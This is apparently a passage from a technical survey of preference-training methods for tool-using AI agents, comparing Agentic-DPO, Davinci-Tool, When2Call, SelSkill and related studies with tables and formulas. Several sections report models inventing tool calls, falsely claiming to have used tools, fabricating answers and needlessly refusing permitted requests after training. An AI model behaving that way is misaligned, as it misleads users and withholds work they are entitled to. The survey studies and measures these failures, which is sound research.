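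The prompt format may explain some of it, and so may the model's reasoning mode, which is on by default in Qwen's release. If the setup prevented the model from using skills it already had, training may have partly restored them. We can't tell from these results whether Agentic-DPO would help a model that starts at 60% or 80%.

Some evidence suggests that the improvement extends beyond the training tasks. After training on ToolACE, the 9-billion-parameter model rose from 82.7% to 84.2% on BFCL v3's standard calls and from 56.1% to 57.2% on live ones. SFT on the same data lowered the live score to 51.5%. The gains are small, but in TOUMAII's experiment, training on either preference dataset lowered the overall BFCL score.

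### A different action may be just as good

Agentic-DPO treats any action not equivalent to the expert's as worse. Like TOUMAII, it can therefore reject a valid call, such as looking up a customer's address first when the expert started with the order.

Taking the most probable alternative makes such errors more likely as the model improves, because that alternative is usually a mistake when the model is weak but may be another good action when it is strong. The same could happen over successive rounds of sampling, as obvious mistakes disappear and valid alternatives remain.

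*PivotRL* (2026), from NVIDIA, gives an idea of how much this matters. It also samples single actions at states from expert recordings, but it trains a 30-billion-parameter model (about 3 billion active at a time) with a form of GRPO. When only an exact copy of the expert's action earned a reward, the model scored 57.3% on τ²-bench, slightly below the 58.4% of SFT on the same data. When any acceptable action earned a reward, it scored 59.7%. The 2.4-point gain is modest, and the scores come from each run's best checkpoint, but the result suggests that penalizing valid alternatives lowers performance. Agentic-DPO's filter for equivalent actions should avoid part of that loss, depending on how broadly it defines equivalence.

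Li and colleagues' experiment gives a stronger warning. They used a language model to find steps where the agent's action looked poor and an expert's alternative looked good, which is already more selective than Agentic-DPO. Training on all 4,126 of these pairs gave 43.6% accuracy. They then let the agent continue from each alternative and kept only the 671 pairs where it went on to succeed. Training on those gave 49.5%, even though the filter probably discarded some good actions because the agent made a mistake later.

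### States the expert never reached

The other main limit is that every pair comes from a state in the recordings. If the expert never searched for the wrong date, the data contains no conversation in which the agent lists flights for March and the customer objects. A deployed agent creates its own history, so an early mistake can take it into situations that training never covered. Sampling new mistakes in each round doesn't change this, because the agent never continues from them.

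The inserted errors help a little, since they teach the model to carry on after a failed call. But the developers choose those errors from the available tools, and the agent might make different ones. Each inserted error is also followed by an error message and then the expert's original next action, while real mistakes are often harder to recover from. *CAST* counts 15 tools in the retail domain, seven of which can change the database. After an agent has cancelled the wrong order, the expert's next step may no longer be right.

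Li and colleagues avoid this by starting from the agent's own failed attempts, so their pairs come from situations it actually encounters. But they need a stronger model that can suggest better actions on demand, and an environment where the agent can resume from the middle of an attempt. Agentic-DPO needs neither, which makes it attractive when good recordings exist but the tools behind them are no longer available.

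## Davinci-Tool: labelling a choice by what happens after it

Agentic-DPO assumes that the expert's action is better than the model's alternative. *Davinci-Tool*, from October 2026, tests whether one action is better than another by comparing their outcomes. It restores a simulated environment to an earlier state, tries different actions from there, and lets the model finish the task after each one. An action that led to success becomes the chosen output, and one that led to failure becomes the rejected output.

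Labelling actions by their outcomes avoids many of the false rejections that come from comparing calls with a reference, because two equally good actions can both end in success, and the method doesn't form a pair from two successes. But it needs environments that a program can rewind, and it judges a single action by the result of a whole run.

### Environments with built-in checks

The developers generated 191 small software systems in areas such as healthcare, online shopping and banking. They combined some of them into 246 larger environments. In one task, the agent reads a note about a call with a supplier, then updates a reminder in a separate app.

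Each task has a starting state and a list of executable checks on the agent's actions and the final state. An attempt succeeds only if it passes every check. If a required change is already in place at the start, the developers revise the task so that an agent can't succeed by doing nothing.

Davinci-Tool first trained Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct by SFT on 30,395 verified demonstrations. At 30 billion parameters, with about 3 billion active at a time, this model is larger than most in this field. The preference pairs come from the SFT model's attempts in the generated environments.

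### From a fork to a pair

1. The SFT model works through a task, always writing the most probable token. This run is the trunk.
2. Before each decision, a program saves the environment, the conversation and the tool list. It keeps up to ten of these points as forks.
3. At each fork, the model samples two alternatives to the trunk's decision.
4. The program restores the saved state, carries out an alternative, and lets the model finish the task, again with the most probable tokens.
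5. The task's checks give each run a 1 or a 0.
6. If one decision led to a 1 and another to a 0, they become a pair. Each fork supplies at most one.

The program reuses the trunk's result at every fork, so a task needs at most 1 + 10 × 2 = 21 complete runs, one for the trunk and two for the alternatives at each of ten forks. The alternatives never branch again, unlike the paths in ToolBench's search trees. The paper doesn't explain how the program picks ten forks from a longer trunk.

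Suppose a user wants a direct flight on 3 April, and the agent has just received the search results (the example is invented):

| Decision at the fork | What happens next | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Book the direct flight (trunk) | The agent confirms the booking | 1 |
| Book the cheaper flight via Frankfurt | The agent confirms the booking | 0 |
| Check the direct flight's baggage rules | The agent books the direct flight | 1 |

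Either successful decision could be the chosen output, and the Frankfurt booking is the rejected one. The later steps determine the label, but DPO trains only on the chosen and rejected turns, so it doesn't penalise good steps that followed a bad decision.

A fork yields no pair if every decision succeeds, every decision fails, or the samples differ only in temporary identifiers. The final dataset has 1,150 pairs, but the paper doesn't report how many tasks or forks it took to get them. At many forks, the sampled decisions may have been effectively the same. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes sampling eight responses at each of 64 restored states in simulated household tasks. In 47 states, all eight responses contained the same action.

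The chosen turns average 68 tokens and the rejected ones 70, so length gives neither side a systematic advantage. Training made one pass over the pairs, and $\beta$ was apparently 1, since the settings list a "base preference scale" of 1.0. At that value, a pair's update shrinks to about half its initial size once the odds of the chosen turn against the rejected one have grown 2.7-fold. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the odds would have to grow 22,000-fold for the same reduction.

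### What DPO added after SFT

The table gives scores in per cent. MCP-Atlas tests agents on tools from many servers, and the developers used the 89 tasks that need no external API keys.

| Test | Original | SFT | SFT, then DPO | Change from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, retail | 68.7 | 73.7 | 79.8 | +6.1 |
| τ²-bench, telecom | 36.0 | 96.5 | 96.5 | 0.0 |
| BFCL v4 multi-turn, standard | 43.0 | 71.5 | 72.5 | +1.0 |
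| BFCL v4 multi-turn, long context | 36.0 | 61.0 | 62.0 | +1.0 |
| BFCL v4 multi-turn, missing function | 17.0 | 63.0 | 61.5 | −1.5 |
| BFCL v4 multi-turn, missing parameter | 25.5 | 47.0 | 55.0 | +8.0 |
| MCP-Atlas | 16.9 | 52.8 | 56.2 | +3.4 |

SFT produced most of the improvement. DPO raised the τ²-bench average by 3.1 points and the BFCL average by 2.2. The BFCL gain amounts to 17 more tasks out of 800, and 16 of those are in the missing-parameter category. That makes some sense, because a typical failure in that category is to change something before the user has supplied a necessary detail. Such a mistake often makes the final state wrong, so it should show up in outcome labels.

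The other gains are less certain. An appendix compares the original and SFT models task by task, and its counts imply that the SFT model solved 91 retail tasks and 49 MCP-Atlas tasks, whereas the main scores imply 84 and 47. The main scores after DPO correspond to 91 and 50, so by the appendix's counts DPO added nothing in retail and one task in MCP-Atlas. The counts may come from a separate run, but then the variation between runs is about as large as the gains credited to DPO.

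The paper shows the change from SFT to DPO but doesn't isolate its cause. It includes no run that continues SFT on the chosen turns alone, and none that uses pairs without outcome checks. Li and colleagues found that, in web research, adding outcome checks to a language model's selection of pairs raised accuracy by about 6 points. The checks alone gave 48.5%, one point below the combination, so they seem to have contributed most of the benefit.

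### How one continuation can mislead

Suppose action A leads to success 60% of the time and action B 50% of the time, and each is continued once, independently. A succeeds and B fails in 30% of trials, which gives the right label, while the reverse happens in 20% and gives the wrong one. In the other 50%, both actions have the same result and there is no pair, so 20 out of every 50 labels, or 40%, are wrong.

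More continuations help slowly. In the table, the action with more successes wins.

| Continuations of each action | Right label | Tie | Wrong label | Share of labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| 10 | 59% | 16% | 25% | 30% |
| 100 | 91% | 2% | 7% | 7% |

Large differences are much easier to detect. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the success rates, the odds that a label from single continuations is right are

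$$\frac{p_A\,(1-p_B)}{p_B\,(1-p_A)}$$

These odds are 1.5 to 1 in the example, but they would be 81 to 1 if A succeeded 90% of the time and B 10%. One continuation is therefore good for identifying a disastrous booking but unreliable for ranking two reasonable searches.

The formula also shows that such labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with the logarithm of an action's odds of success as its hidden reward. DPO's derivation allows for such noisy labels, which favour the better action on average. But the errors cancel only over many similar choices, and the 1,150 pairs are spread over 1,049 different contexts.

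*Davinci-Tool* always takes the most probable token when generating continuations, so its results are repeatable but not necessarily representative. An action that would succeed in 60% of ordinary runs gets a 1 or a 0 from a single run, and a slight change of wording at the fork might have reversed that score. Repeating the run would give the same score, so the developers would have to sample different continuations to estimate how often the action succeeds.

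Reusing the trunk can also cause several pairs to be mislabelled because of one mistake. Suppose the agent makes nine good decisions in the trunk and then books the wrong flight. At an earlier fork, an equally good alternative may lead to a run that happens to avoid the mistake. The trunk's good decision then becomes the rejected output, and this can happen at every fork before the error.

It is possible to measure how much the action matters before training on it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Critical-State RL*, sample several actions from one state and several continuations of each. They then split the variance of the outcome $z$:

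$$\mathrm{Var}(z) = \mathrm{Var}_a\big(\mathbb{E}[z \mid a]\big) + \mathbb{E}_a\big[\mathrm{Var}(z \mid a)\big]$$

The first term comes from the choice of action $a$ and the second from everything afterwards. If an agent picks A and B equally often, the terms are 0.0025 and 0.245, so the choice explains only 1% of the variance.

Davinci-Tool tests the idea with reinforcement learning on BFCL tasks where a tool is missing at first. Training a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model on the turn with more action-related variance raised accuracy from 14% to 28%. Training on the other candidate turn lowered it to 9.5%. The same measurement could help select forks for DPO, but the paper doesn't test that.

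### The cost of repeated continuations

The number of continuations needed depends on the size of the differences. *ForkGRPO* (2026) estimated whether each stretch of a solution to a maths problem raised or lowered the chance of success. Estimates from two continuations agreed with those from 32 on the direction of the change 74.4% of the time, rising to 92.3% with eight. The smaller samples came from the same 32 continuations, which inflates the agreement.

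Ten continuations per decision would raise the maximum for a *Davinci-Tool* task from 21 runs to about 300. *ProAct* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model needs 3 to 6 seconds per step. At ten steps per run, 21 runs would take 10 to 21 minutes one after another, and 300 would take 2.5 to 5 hours. Running them in parallel would take less time but the same amount of computation. *ProAct* avoids this computation by letting a random player finish games such as 2048, but random actions would be no use for booking flights.

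Hard tasks need even more continuations. If the right action leads to success only 5% of the time, it takes 20 continuations on average to see one success. *The Variance of Thought* (2026) proves that branching at the fork doesn't remove this requirement.

Testing fewer forks saves money. Li and colleagues ran alternatives only at steps that their language model had flagged. These runs used about 27 million tokens, on top of the 141 million used for flagging. But they ran each alternative only once, so these labels are noisy too.

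Another option is to remove luck that comes from the environment. In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) trained an agent with GRPO in a simulated office where tools failed at random. The final success rate was 5.1 points higher when competing attempts faced the same schedule of failures than when failures were independent. The shared schedule did better in all three training runs, but the experiment missed Sakib's main preregistered criterion. Restored branches could share a failure schedule in the same way.

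### EvoCUA matches attempts without rerunning them

Xue, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *EvoCUA*, build pairs from finished attempts by agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse clicks and key presses. They match each failed attempt with a successful one at the same or an equivalent task. They then look for a critical forking point, the first step where the two attempts take different actions from equivalent computer states.

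Each such point can give two pairs. Suppose the agent should click "Save as" but clicks "Print":

- The correction pair starts from the screen before the mistake. The chosen output is the click on "Save as", with new reasoning from a language model, and the rejected output is the click on "Print".
- The reflection pair starts from the print dialogue. The chosen output notices the unexpected screen and plans a way out, while the rejected output carries on as if nothing had happened.

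Reflection pairs teach an agent to recover from its own mistakes, something Agentic-DPO's expert recordings rarely show. But nobody runs the proposed recovery to see if it works. As printed, the algorithm also fills the chosen output with the action that would have been right one step earlier, which may no longer work. For example, if the agent opened the print dialogue when it should have clicked "Save as", clicking "Save as" may do nothing while the dialogue is open.

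On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, DPO on these pairs raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter model by 3.21 points and that of a 72-billion-parameter model by 3.02. Xue and colleagues didn't test the two kinds of pair separately, so either could account for the gain.

The first difference between a failed and a successful attempt may also be harmless. Tang's annotation filter removed 57% of candidate τ²-bench pairs in retail, 26% in airline, 14% in telecom and 12% in banking. In these pairs, the successful attempt had already made an error or the rejected action was correct. Without annotations or reruns, many of them would have stayed in the training data.

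### When a program can restore the environment

Restoration works best when everything that matters is inside software the developers control. *Davinci-Tool* lists containers, filesystem images and database snapshots among its methods. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes general tools for restoring running processes, such as CRIU and DMTCP, and a system called DeltaBox that also restores an agent's files. The conversation must also be restored, or it will still mention a booking that no longer exists. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) save the state of the software and the conversation before every action so that an agent can recover from errors during a task.

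A restored environment may still behave differently the second time. Xue and colleagues found that delays, network problems and small changes in how the screen is drawn made success rates vary even when the model's sampling was deterministic. When they restore desktops to create demonstrations of error correction, they discard any desktop that doesn't match its original state.

Comparing branches is harder when the agent uses live services. A flight search changes nothing, so an agent can safely repeat it, but the prices may have changed by the time the second branch runs. Saved responses solve this only for searches that somebody has already made. Sending an email or charging a card has effects that restoring a snapshot cannot undo. A refund may return the money, but the customer has still received the confirmation and the airline may keep a fee. To compare such actions, developers need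 a test account or a simulated copy of the service, and mistakes in the copy can produce wrong labels.

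## Training a model when not to call a tool

Most of the preference pairs described so far teach an agent which call to make. Whether to call a tool is a separate decision, and a model can get worse at it while its calls improve. For example, the chosen output in TOUMAII's pairs is always a call, and training on them made Granite worse at declining when no tool fitted.

*To Call or Not to Call* (2026) offers a practical test of whether a call is needed. It runs a model on the same task once without the tool and once with the tool required, then compares the scores. If the tool doesn't improve the result, the call wasn't needed, whether because the model already knew the answer or because the tool couldn't help. Combining need with action gives four cases, shown here for an agent that can only search for flights:

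| | The agent calls the tool | The agent doesn't call |
|---|---|---|
| Call needed | Right: it searches for flights to Oslo | Wrong: it refuses, or invents a flight |
| Call not needed | Wrong: it looks for a train with the flight tool, or runs a search to find out which country Oslo is in | Right: it says it can't search for trains, or answers "Norway" |

To train an agent on whether to call a tool, a preference pair compares a call with a response that makes no call in the same situation. If a call is needed, it is preferred to a refusal or a guess, which trains the agent to act. Pairs that train restraint come from situations where the agent shouldn't call a tool, and the preferred response is an honest refusal or a direct answer. TTPA's pairs compare nearly identical calls where a call is needed, so they train the agent only in how to call. When a required detail is missing, as in DiaTool-DPO,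 calling immediately is also a mistake, and the agent should ask the user instead.

### If every chosen output is a call

A small calculation shows why a dataset needs both rows. Suppose training could change only one thing, a general inclination to call tools whatever the request. Let $b$ be the increase in the log-odds of calling since the start of training. Ignoring the exact wording of the outputs, the implicit reward margin is $\beta b$ for a pair that prefers a call to plain text, and $-\beta b$ for a pair that prefers plain text. If a share $q$ of these pairs prefers plain text, the average DPO loss is

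$$-(1-q)\log\sigma(\beta b) - q\log\sigma(-\beta b)$$

When $q$ is zero, the loss keeps falling as $b$ rises. Calling is then the feature that separates chosen from rejected, and the model can reduce the loss without reading the request. Otherwise the loss is lowest at

$$b = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-q}{q}$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1 and plain text as the preferred response in one of every ten call-versus-text pairs, the best $b$ is 22, which would multiply the odds of calling by more than a billion. Training would stop long before that, but a few abstention examples do little to limit the bias. When calls and plain text are preferred equally often, the best $b$ is zero, and the model can reduce the loss only by distinguishing situations that need a call from those that don't. Pairs that compare two calls have no effect on $b$, so adding more of them doesn't restore the balance.

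A real model can learn many other features, so equal shares aren't necessarily ideal. But the problem also appears in reinforcement learning. *ASTRA* (2026) trained agents with and without irrelevant tools in the tool list, and the agents that saw only the tools they needed did worst. Its results also suggest that the irrelevant tools should range from obviously unrelated ones to ones that almost fit the task.

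### When2Call and the price of caution

NVIDIA's *When2Call* supplies training pairs from both rows. Its test has 3,652 questions, each with four possible responses: a tool call, a follow-up question, an admission that the model can't answer, and a direct answer. All the questions require a tool, for instance because they concern live information, so any direct answer is made up. Many of the mismatches between the question and the available tools are subtle, such as a request for a student's grades when the only tool retrieves student records.

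For each training question, the correct response is the chosen output and a random one of the other three is the rejected output. To keep the model from getting worse at calling tools, the researchers mixed these pairs with an equal number that each contained a correct call and a deliberately damaged one. They then trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters using reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO), a method related to DPO. The table shows the larger model's results, with counts from When2Call and percentages from BFCL.

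| | Ordinary SFT | SFT with When2Call data | Ordinary SFT, then RPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called when a call was right (of 1,295) | 1,261 | 1,143 | 992 |
| Called when a call was wrong (of 2,357) | 1,275 | 566 | 365 |
| Asked when a question was right (of 1,062) | 288 | 752 | 681 |
| Admitted inability when that was right (of 1,295) | 218 | 520 | 850 |
| BFCL, live calls | 62.2% | 57.5% | 62.5% |
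| BFCL, irrelevance | 36.3% | 61.0% | 78.1% |

In the researchers' own test, RPO reduced right calls as well as wrong ones. It made 910 fewer wrong calls and 269 fewer right ones than ordinary SFT. Compared with SFT on the When2Call data, it made 201 fewer wrong calls and 151 fewer right ones, which is a bad tradeoff if users mostly ask for things the tools can do. The BFCL scores, by contrast, suggest that RPO taught the model to abstain without making its calls worse, and the researchers present it as a way to balance abstaining and calling.

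The drop in correct tool calls may be overstated, because the test compares the probabilities of four prewritten responses instead of letting the model write its own. When the RPO model wrote its own responses and GPT-4 Turbo classified them, its F1 score was 66.1, compared with 52.4 on the prewritten responses.

The loss is also surprising because the pairs favoured calling a tool. By the published counts, a call was preferred to text in about 4,500 pairs, and text to a call in about 2,000. One possible reason is that "I can't answer that" looks much the same whatever the request, while every correct call is different, so a preference for that reply generalizes more easily. The RPO model gave this kind of reply to 138 questions that it could have answered with a tool, up from 7 after ordinary SFT.

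A model can also respond badly without calling a tool. In 1,295 cases where no tool fitted, Qwen2.5-72B produced a response saying so in only 56, and a follow-up question that couldn't help in 599. A test that checks only for the absence of a call would count both kinds of response as correct.

A later study shows a similar problem without preference pairs. In *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on When2Call data with GRPO. Their own method, TRUST, gives more reward for the right decision when the model is more certain of it than of the wrong ones. The results are percentages. ToolSandbox is a separate benchmark of interactive tool use.

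| | Untrained | GRPO | TRUST |
|---|---|---|---|
| When2Call accuracy | 69.4 | 72.5 | 80.8 |
| Invented tools | 41.5 | 5.7 | 17.8 |
| False direct answers | 17.1 | 24.8 | 5.1 |
| ToolSandbox | 52.9 | 39.4 | 56.4 |

With plain GRPO, the model mostly stopped inventing tools but made up more answers. It also declined to act so often that its ToolSandbox score fell by 13 points, even though its When2Call accuracy improved. TRUST avoided that loss and reached about the same When2Call accuracy as Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 80.5%.

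### Invented tools after training to reason

Training can make a model call tools too readily even when nobody intends it. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models invent more tool calls as they get better at reasoning. Its benchmark has two requests for each of 296 tools. In the first, the user names the tool but the model has no tools at all. For example, when a user asked for a restaurant's address through `get_restaurant_address`, Qwen2.5-7B claimed to have used the tool and gave an address in "Foodville". In the second, the user describes a task and the model has only an unrelated tool. The model can't fulfil either request and should say so. Another language model counts invented calls, uses of the unrelated tool and made-up answers as failures.

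Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on synthetic tasks that require tools, then tried two remedies. The middle columns show the failure rate in per cent, and the last column shows the reward on the synthetic tasks.

| Model | No tool | Unrelated tool | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| Trained to call without reasoning first | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason, then call | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |
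| The reasoning model, with a warning in the prompt | 87.5 | 98.9 | 0.44 |
| The reasoning model, after DPO | 55.8 | 71.4 | 0.34 |

The two training runs used the same data, reward and settings, and differed only in whether the model had to write out its reasoning before acting. Comparing them gives the best evidence that reasoning itself matters. However, the reasoning model also learned the task much better, so its failures may be partly due to how thoroughly it learned to call tools. Every training task came with tools that could solve it, so the model never earned a reward for declining to call one.

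That can't be the whole explanation, because failures also rose when Yin and colleagues trained the model on school maths problems without any tools. The model also didn't simply forget how to follow instructions, since its score on IFEval, which tests that ability, fell only from 62.4 to 59.8 after the reasoning training.

Another comparison switches on a model's reasoning mode without changing its weights. Qwen3-8B's failure rate rose from 36.2% to 56.8% when it was given an unrelated tool, but only from 4.1% to 5.4%, a difference of four requests, when it was given no tool. Among much larger models, the reasoning version of Kimi-K2 failed on 4.4% of the requests without a tool, compared with 1.0% for the ordinary version. Failure rates were higher with reasoning in all these comparisons, but the jump to 90% comes from one 7-billion-parameter model. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they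 have no complete causal explanation.

Their DPO data covers both rows of the table at the start of this section. When the necessary tool is missing, the chosen response says so and the rejected one invents the tool and its output. When the tool is available, the chosen response uses it correctly and the rejected one refuses needlessly. Training on these pairs reversed just over 60% of the increase in failures on both tests, but also about half of the gain in reward. DPO seems to have moved the model partway back to where it started instead of teaching it when each behaviour is right.

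One DPO run on one model can't establish Yin and colleagues' conclusion that reducing invented calls unavoidably makes an agent less useful, especially since they didn't try different proportions of the two kinds of pair.

*ZoomLynx* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2026) offers contrary evidence from a 4-billion-parameter vision model that can enlarge part of an image before answering a question about it. More than 7,000 preference pairs favored zooming when the answer depended on a small detail and answering directly otherwise. DPO on these pairs reduced needless calls without making the model miss more of the necessary ones. A version trained by online reinforcement learning with a penalty for each call, however, lost some necessary calls. Deciding whether to zoom is simpler than choosing among many tools, but the result suggests that reducing needless calls need not mean missing more necessary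 ones.

### Calls for answers the model already knows

A tool can work correctly without improving a model's answers. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, using maths problems and a Python interpreter. For each problem, they sampled 1,024 answers without the tool and used the share that were correct to measure how well the model could solve it unaided. The number of calls did not fall as this share rose, even though the model had less need of the tool. Qwen3-8B made an average of 2.2 calls on problems it solved more than 80% of the time unaided, and access to the tool tended to lower its accuracy on those problems.

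Zeng and colleagues attribute unnecessary tool calls partly to a "knowledge epistemic illusion", meaning that models underestimate what they know. But the number of calls doesn't show how well a model can recognise what it knows, because a model may still call a tool it recognises as unnecessary if training doesn't penalise calls. Zeng and colleagues' other explanation also concerns training rewards. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B with rewards only for correct final answers, its calls rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem.

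*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) takes the opposite view. Its benchmark ranges from tasks that models can mostly solve without tools to tasks that they almost never can. The former reveal needless calls, and the latter reveal missed ones.

To reduce tool overuse, Zeng and colleagues built preference pairs from attempts at GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. The chosen attempt reached the right answer with few calls, typically none or one, and the rejected attempt made far more. The paper describes the training inconsistently. Its formula is for repeated rounds of DPO on single steps, but the experimental details describe one pass over the data, using whole attempts.

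On a combined test set, tool calls fell by 22.7% for Qwen3-8B and by 82.8% for ReTool-32B, a model previently trained by reinforcement learning to use Python. Accuracy rose by about 1 and 3 points, respectively. More than 95% of that set comes from GSM8K, so the separate results for each benchmark are more informative. AIME, a maths competition, is much harder than GSM8K.

| Model and test | Accuracy (%) | Calls per problem |
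|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 86.1 → 89.6 | 2.2 → 1.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 43.3 → 33.3 | 1.9 → 1.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 26.7 → 33.3 | 1.2 → 1.5 |
| ReTool-32B, GSM8K | 87.3 → 94.2 | 2.5 → 0.5 |
| ReTool-32B, AIME 2024 | 50.0 → 53.3 | 3.1 → 1.2 |
| ReTool-32B, AIME 2025 | 36.7 → 43.3 | 3.1 → 2.5 |

ReTool-32B improved on all three tests while making fewer calls. Qwen3-8B's results on the competition problems are mixed, but each year has only 30 problems, so a 10-point change is a difference of three problems.

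In all of these pairs, the preferred response makes fewer calls, so they could teach a general reluctance to use tools, just as TOUMAII's pairs taught a general eagerness. That reluctance would do less harm in maths tests because a model can always attempt a calculation unaided, whereas it can't work out tomorrow's ticket prices. An agent with a wider range of tools would also need pairs in which the preferred response makes the call.

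*Learning When Not to Act* (2026) argues that a fixed penalty for each tool call discourages calls even on questions too hard to answer without tools. It instead proposes disabling tools in some training attempts and comparing these with attempts at the same question where tools are available.

### Trying the task with and without the call

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Skill or Skip?*, apply a similar comparison to single decisions in the middle of a task. They study skills, which are packaged instructions or action sequences that an agent loads by calling them. A relevant skill can still do harm. In one BFCL task, a user wanted to buy 100 shares at a limit of $150. The agent called a skill for placing stock orders, which led it to look up the live price of $227.16. It used that price instead of the limit, and the order failed because the account held too little money. In 513 pairs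 of runs with and without access to skills, access improved the outcome in 13.5% and worsened it in 8.4%.

The SelSkill method creates forks at points where the model is uncertain about its next token. A temporary prompt makes the agent use the skill in one continuation and skip it in the other. As in *Davinci-Tool*, a successful continuation is preferred to a failed one, and two failures produce no pair. If both continuations succeed, SelSkill prefers the shorter one. The DPO loss covers only the first three agent turns after the fork, to keep the training signal close to the decision. In about 24% of these local pairs, the preferred continuation uses the skill.

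SelSkill combines the local pairs with pairs of whole attempts, one successful and one failed. Chen and colleagues tested each kind separately with Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. The last column is the share of skill calls that ran without an error.

| Training | Tasks completed (%) | Skill calls per task | Valid skill calls (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, no skills available | 78.9 | – | – |
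| None, skills available | 75.8 | 2.55 | 70.9 |
| Whole attempts only | 75.0 | 1.30 | 75.4 |
| Local pairs only, forks at uncertain points | 70.3 | 1.77 | 81.0 |
| Local pairs only, forks at skill calls | 80.5 | 4.29 | 41.7 |
| Whole attempts and uncertain forks | 82.8 | 0.66 | 94.1 |

The combined method did best on all three measures, plausibly because the local pairs show which decision mattered while the whole attempts keep the agent focused on finishing the task. The percentages imply a test of 128 tasks, so its lead over whole attempts alone is 10 tasks, or about one and a half standard errors. Its lead over the uncertain forks alone is 16 tasks, which is harder to explain by chance. Two further rounds of training raised the combined method's score to 86.7%.

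It is unclear why local pairs from forks at skill calls made the agent use skills so much more often. In a related experiment, only 31% of the pairs from such forks preferred the skill, so the calculation at the start of this section would predict fewer calls.

A prompt that discouraged unnecessary skill calls lowered the agent's completion rate from 75.8% to 71.9%. Yin and colleagues' warning had made little difference, so instructions seem to be a weak substitute for training here.

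The best evidence that SelSkill teaches a model when to call a tool, and not just to call tools less often, comes from PopQA, a set of factual questions not used in its training. For questions about well-known subjects, the trained model looked things up 57% of the time, down from 78%. For obscure subjects, where it was less likely to know the answer, lookups fell only from 94% to 87%. Accuracy rose by about 2 points in both groups. On BFCL, the trained agent used skills more often than before and completed 24.2% of tasks, up from 18.5%.

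Preferring the shorter of two successes requires more caution when mistakes are serious. Suppose an agent can check the price again before booking a flight, and the check prevents a wrong booking in one run out of ten. In the other nine, both continuations succeed and the one without the check is shorter, so nine of the ten pairs train the agent to skip the check, even if a wrong booking does far more harm than an extra lookup. *Davinci-Tool* would form no pair in those nine cases. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks don't fully represent tasks with irreversible effects.

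Sometimes the reason to stop appears only after the agent has started. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests this with legitimate tasks that become problematic during execution, and accepts either a refusal or a request for clarification. SelSkill's forks occur partway through a task, but it discards a fork when both continuations fail, so a task that has become impossible yields no pair to teach the agent to stop.

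## What the size of a gap between two outputs means

Some preference pairs differ by one digit in a date, and others by whether the agent acts at all. Researchers often call this difference a gap or a margin, but they use those words for three separate quantities:

- The score gap is the difference between the scores that a rule or judge gives the two outputs.
- The implicit reward margin, which DPO pushes up, is $\beta$ times the difference between their log-ratios.
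- The outcome gap is the difference in how often the agent completes the task after one output rather than the other.

### Three gaps in one pair

In the flight search from Lisbon to Oslo on 3 April, the rejected call swaps the day and month and searches for 4 March. Suppose the agent books the right flight in 90% of runs after the correct search, but in only 20% after the wrong one, when the user notices that the results are for March.

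| Quantity | Value for this pair | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Score gap, by TOUMAII's formula | 1.00 − 0.83 = 0.17 | The scoring rule and the number of arguments |
| Implicit reward margin, partway through training | 0.07 | The amount of training, the reference model and $\beta$ |
| Outcome gap (invented) | 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 | The agent's later behaviour, the user and the tools |

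The three numbers have different units, so it is more useful to compare this pair with another on each measure. A second pair might have the same chosen call but a rejected output that contains no call. Its score gap is 1.00, the largest possible, but its outcome gap may be only 0.30, because a user who gets no flights can ask again. The missing call therefore looks about six times as bad as the wrong date when measured by score gap, but less than half as bad when measured by outcome gap. The implicit reward margin is zero for every pair at the start of training, so at that point it ranks the two pairs equally.

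### DPO keeps only the order

*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) points out that DPO uses only the order of the two outputs, even when the developers know how much better one is. The loss does not include the score or the outcome, so both flight pairs start with a loss of 0.693 and the same weight. Any later difference between the pairs comes from how easily the model learns to separate the two outputs in each.

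Training on a small difference between two outputs can change a model by much more than that difference. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) started with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. They used DPO to make it prefer responses with three headings to responses with two. The trained model wrote 81.1 headings per response, turning nearly every word into a heading. When they reversed the preference, it wrote 1.1, and when both responses had three headings, it wrote 6.1. The one-heading difference set the direction of the change, but the loss did not limit how far the change went.

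DPO weights each pair during training by $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$. A pair with a margin of −3 gets 1.9 times its starting weight, and a pair with a margin of 3 gets a tenth of it. The extra weight helps when the model is slow to learn a real distinction. But a margin can also stay negative because the label is wrong and the rest of the data contradicts it, in which case DPO gives extra weight to a mislabelled pair.

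A model can have a positive margin on a pair and still prefer the rejected call. *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2024) interprets DPO as a smooth approximation to maximising the number of pairs with a positive margin, where a positive margin indicates that the model distinguishes the two outputs better than the reference model did. Suppose the reference model gives the right date a probability of 0.10 and the wrong date 0.80, and training changes these to 0.25 and 0.65. The log-ratios are 0.92 and −0.21, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 the margin is 0.11. The pair counts as correctly ranked, but the model is still more than twice as likely to write the wrong date.

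### What a reward gap means under Bradley-Terry

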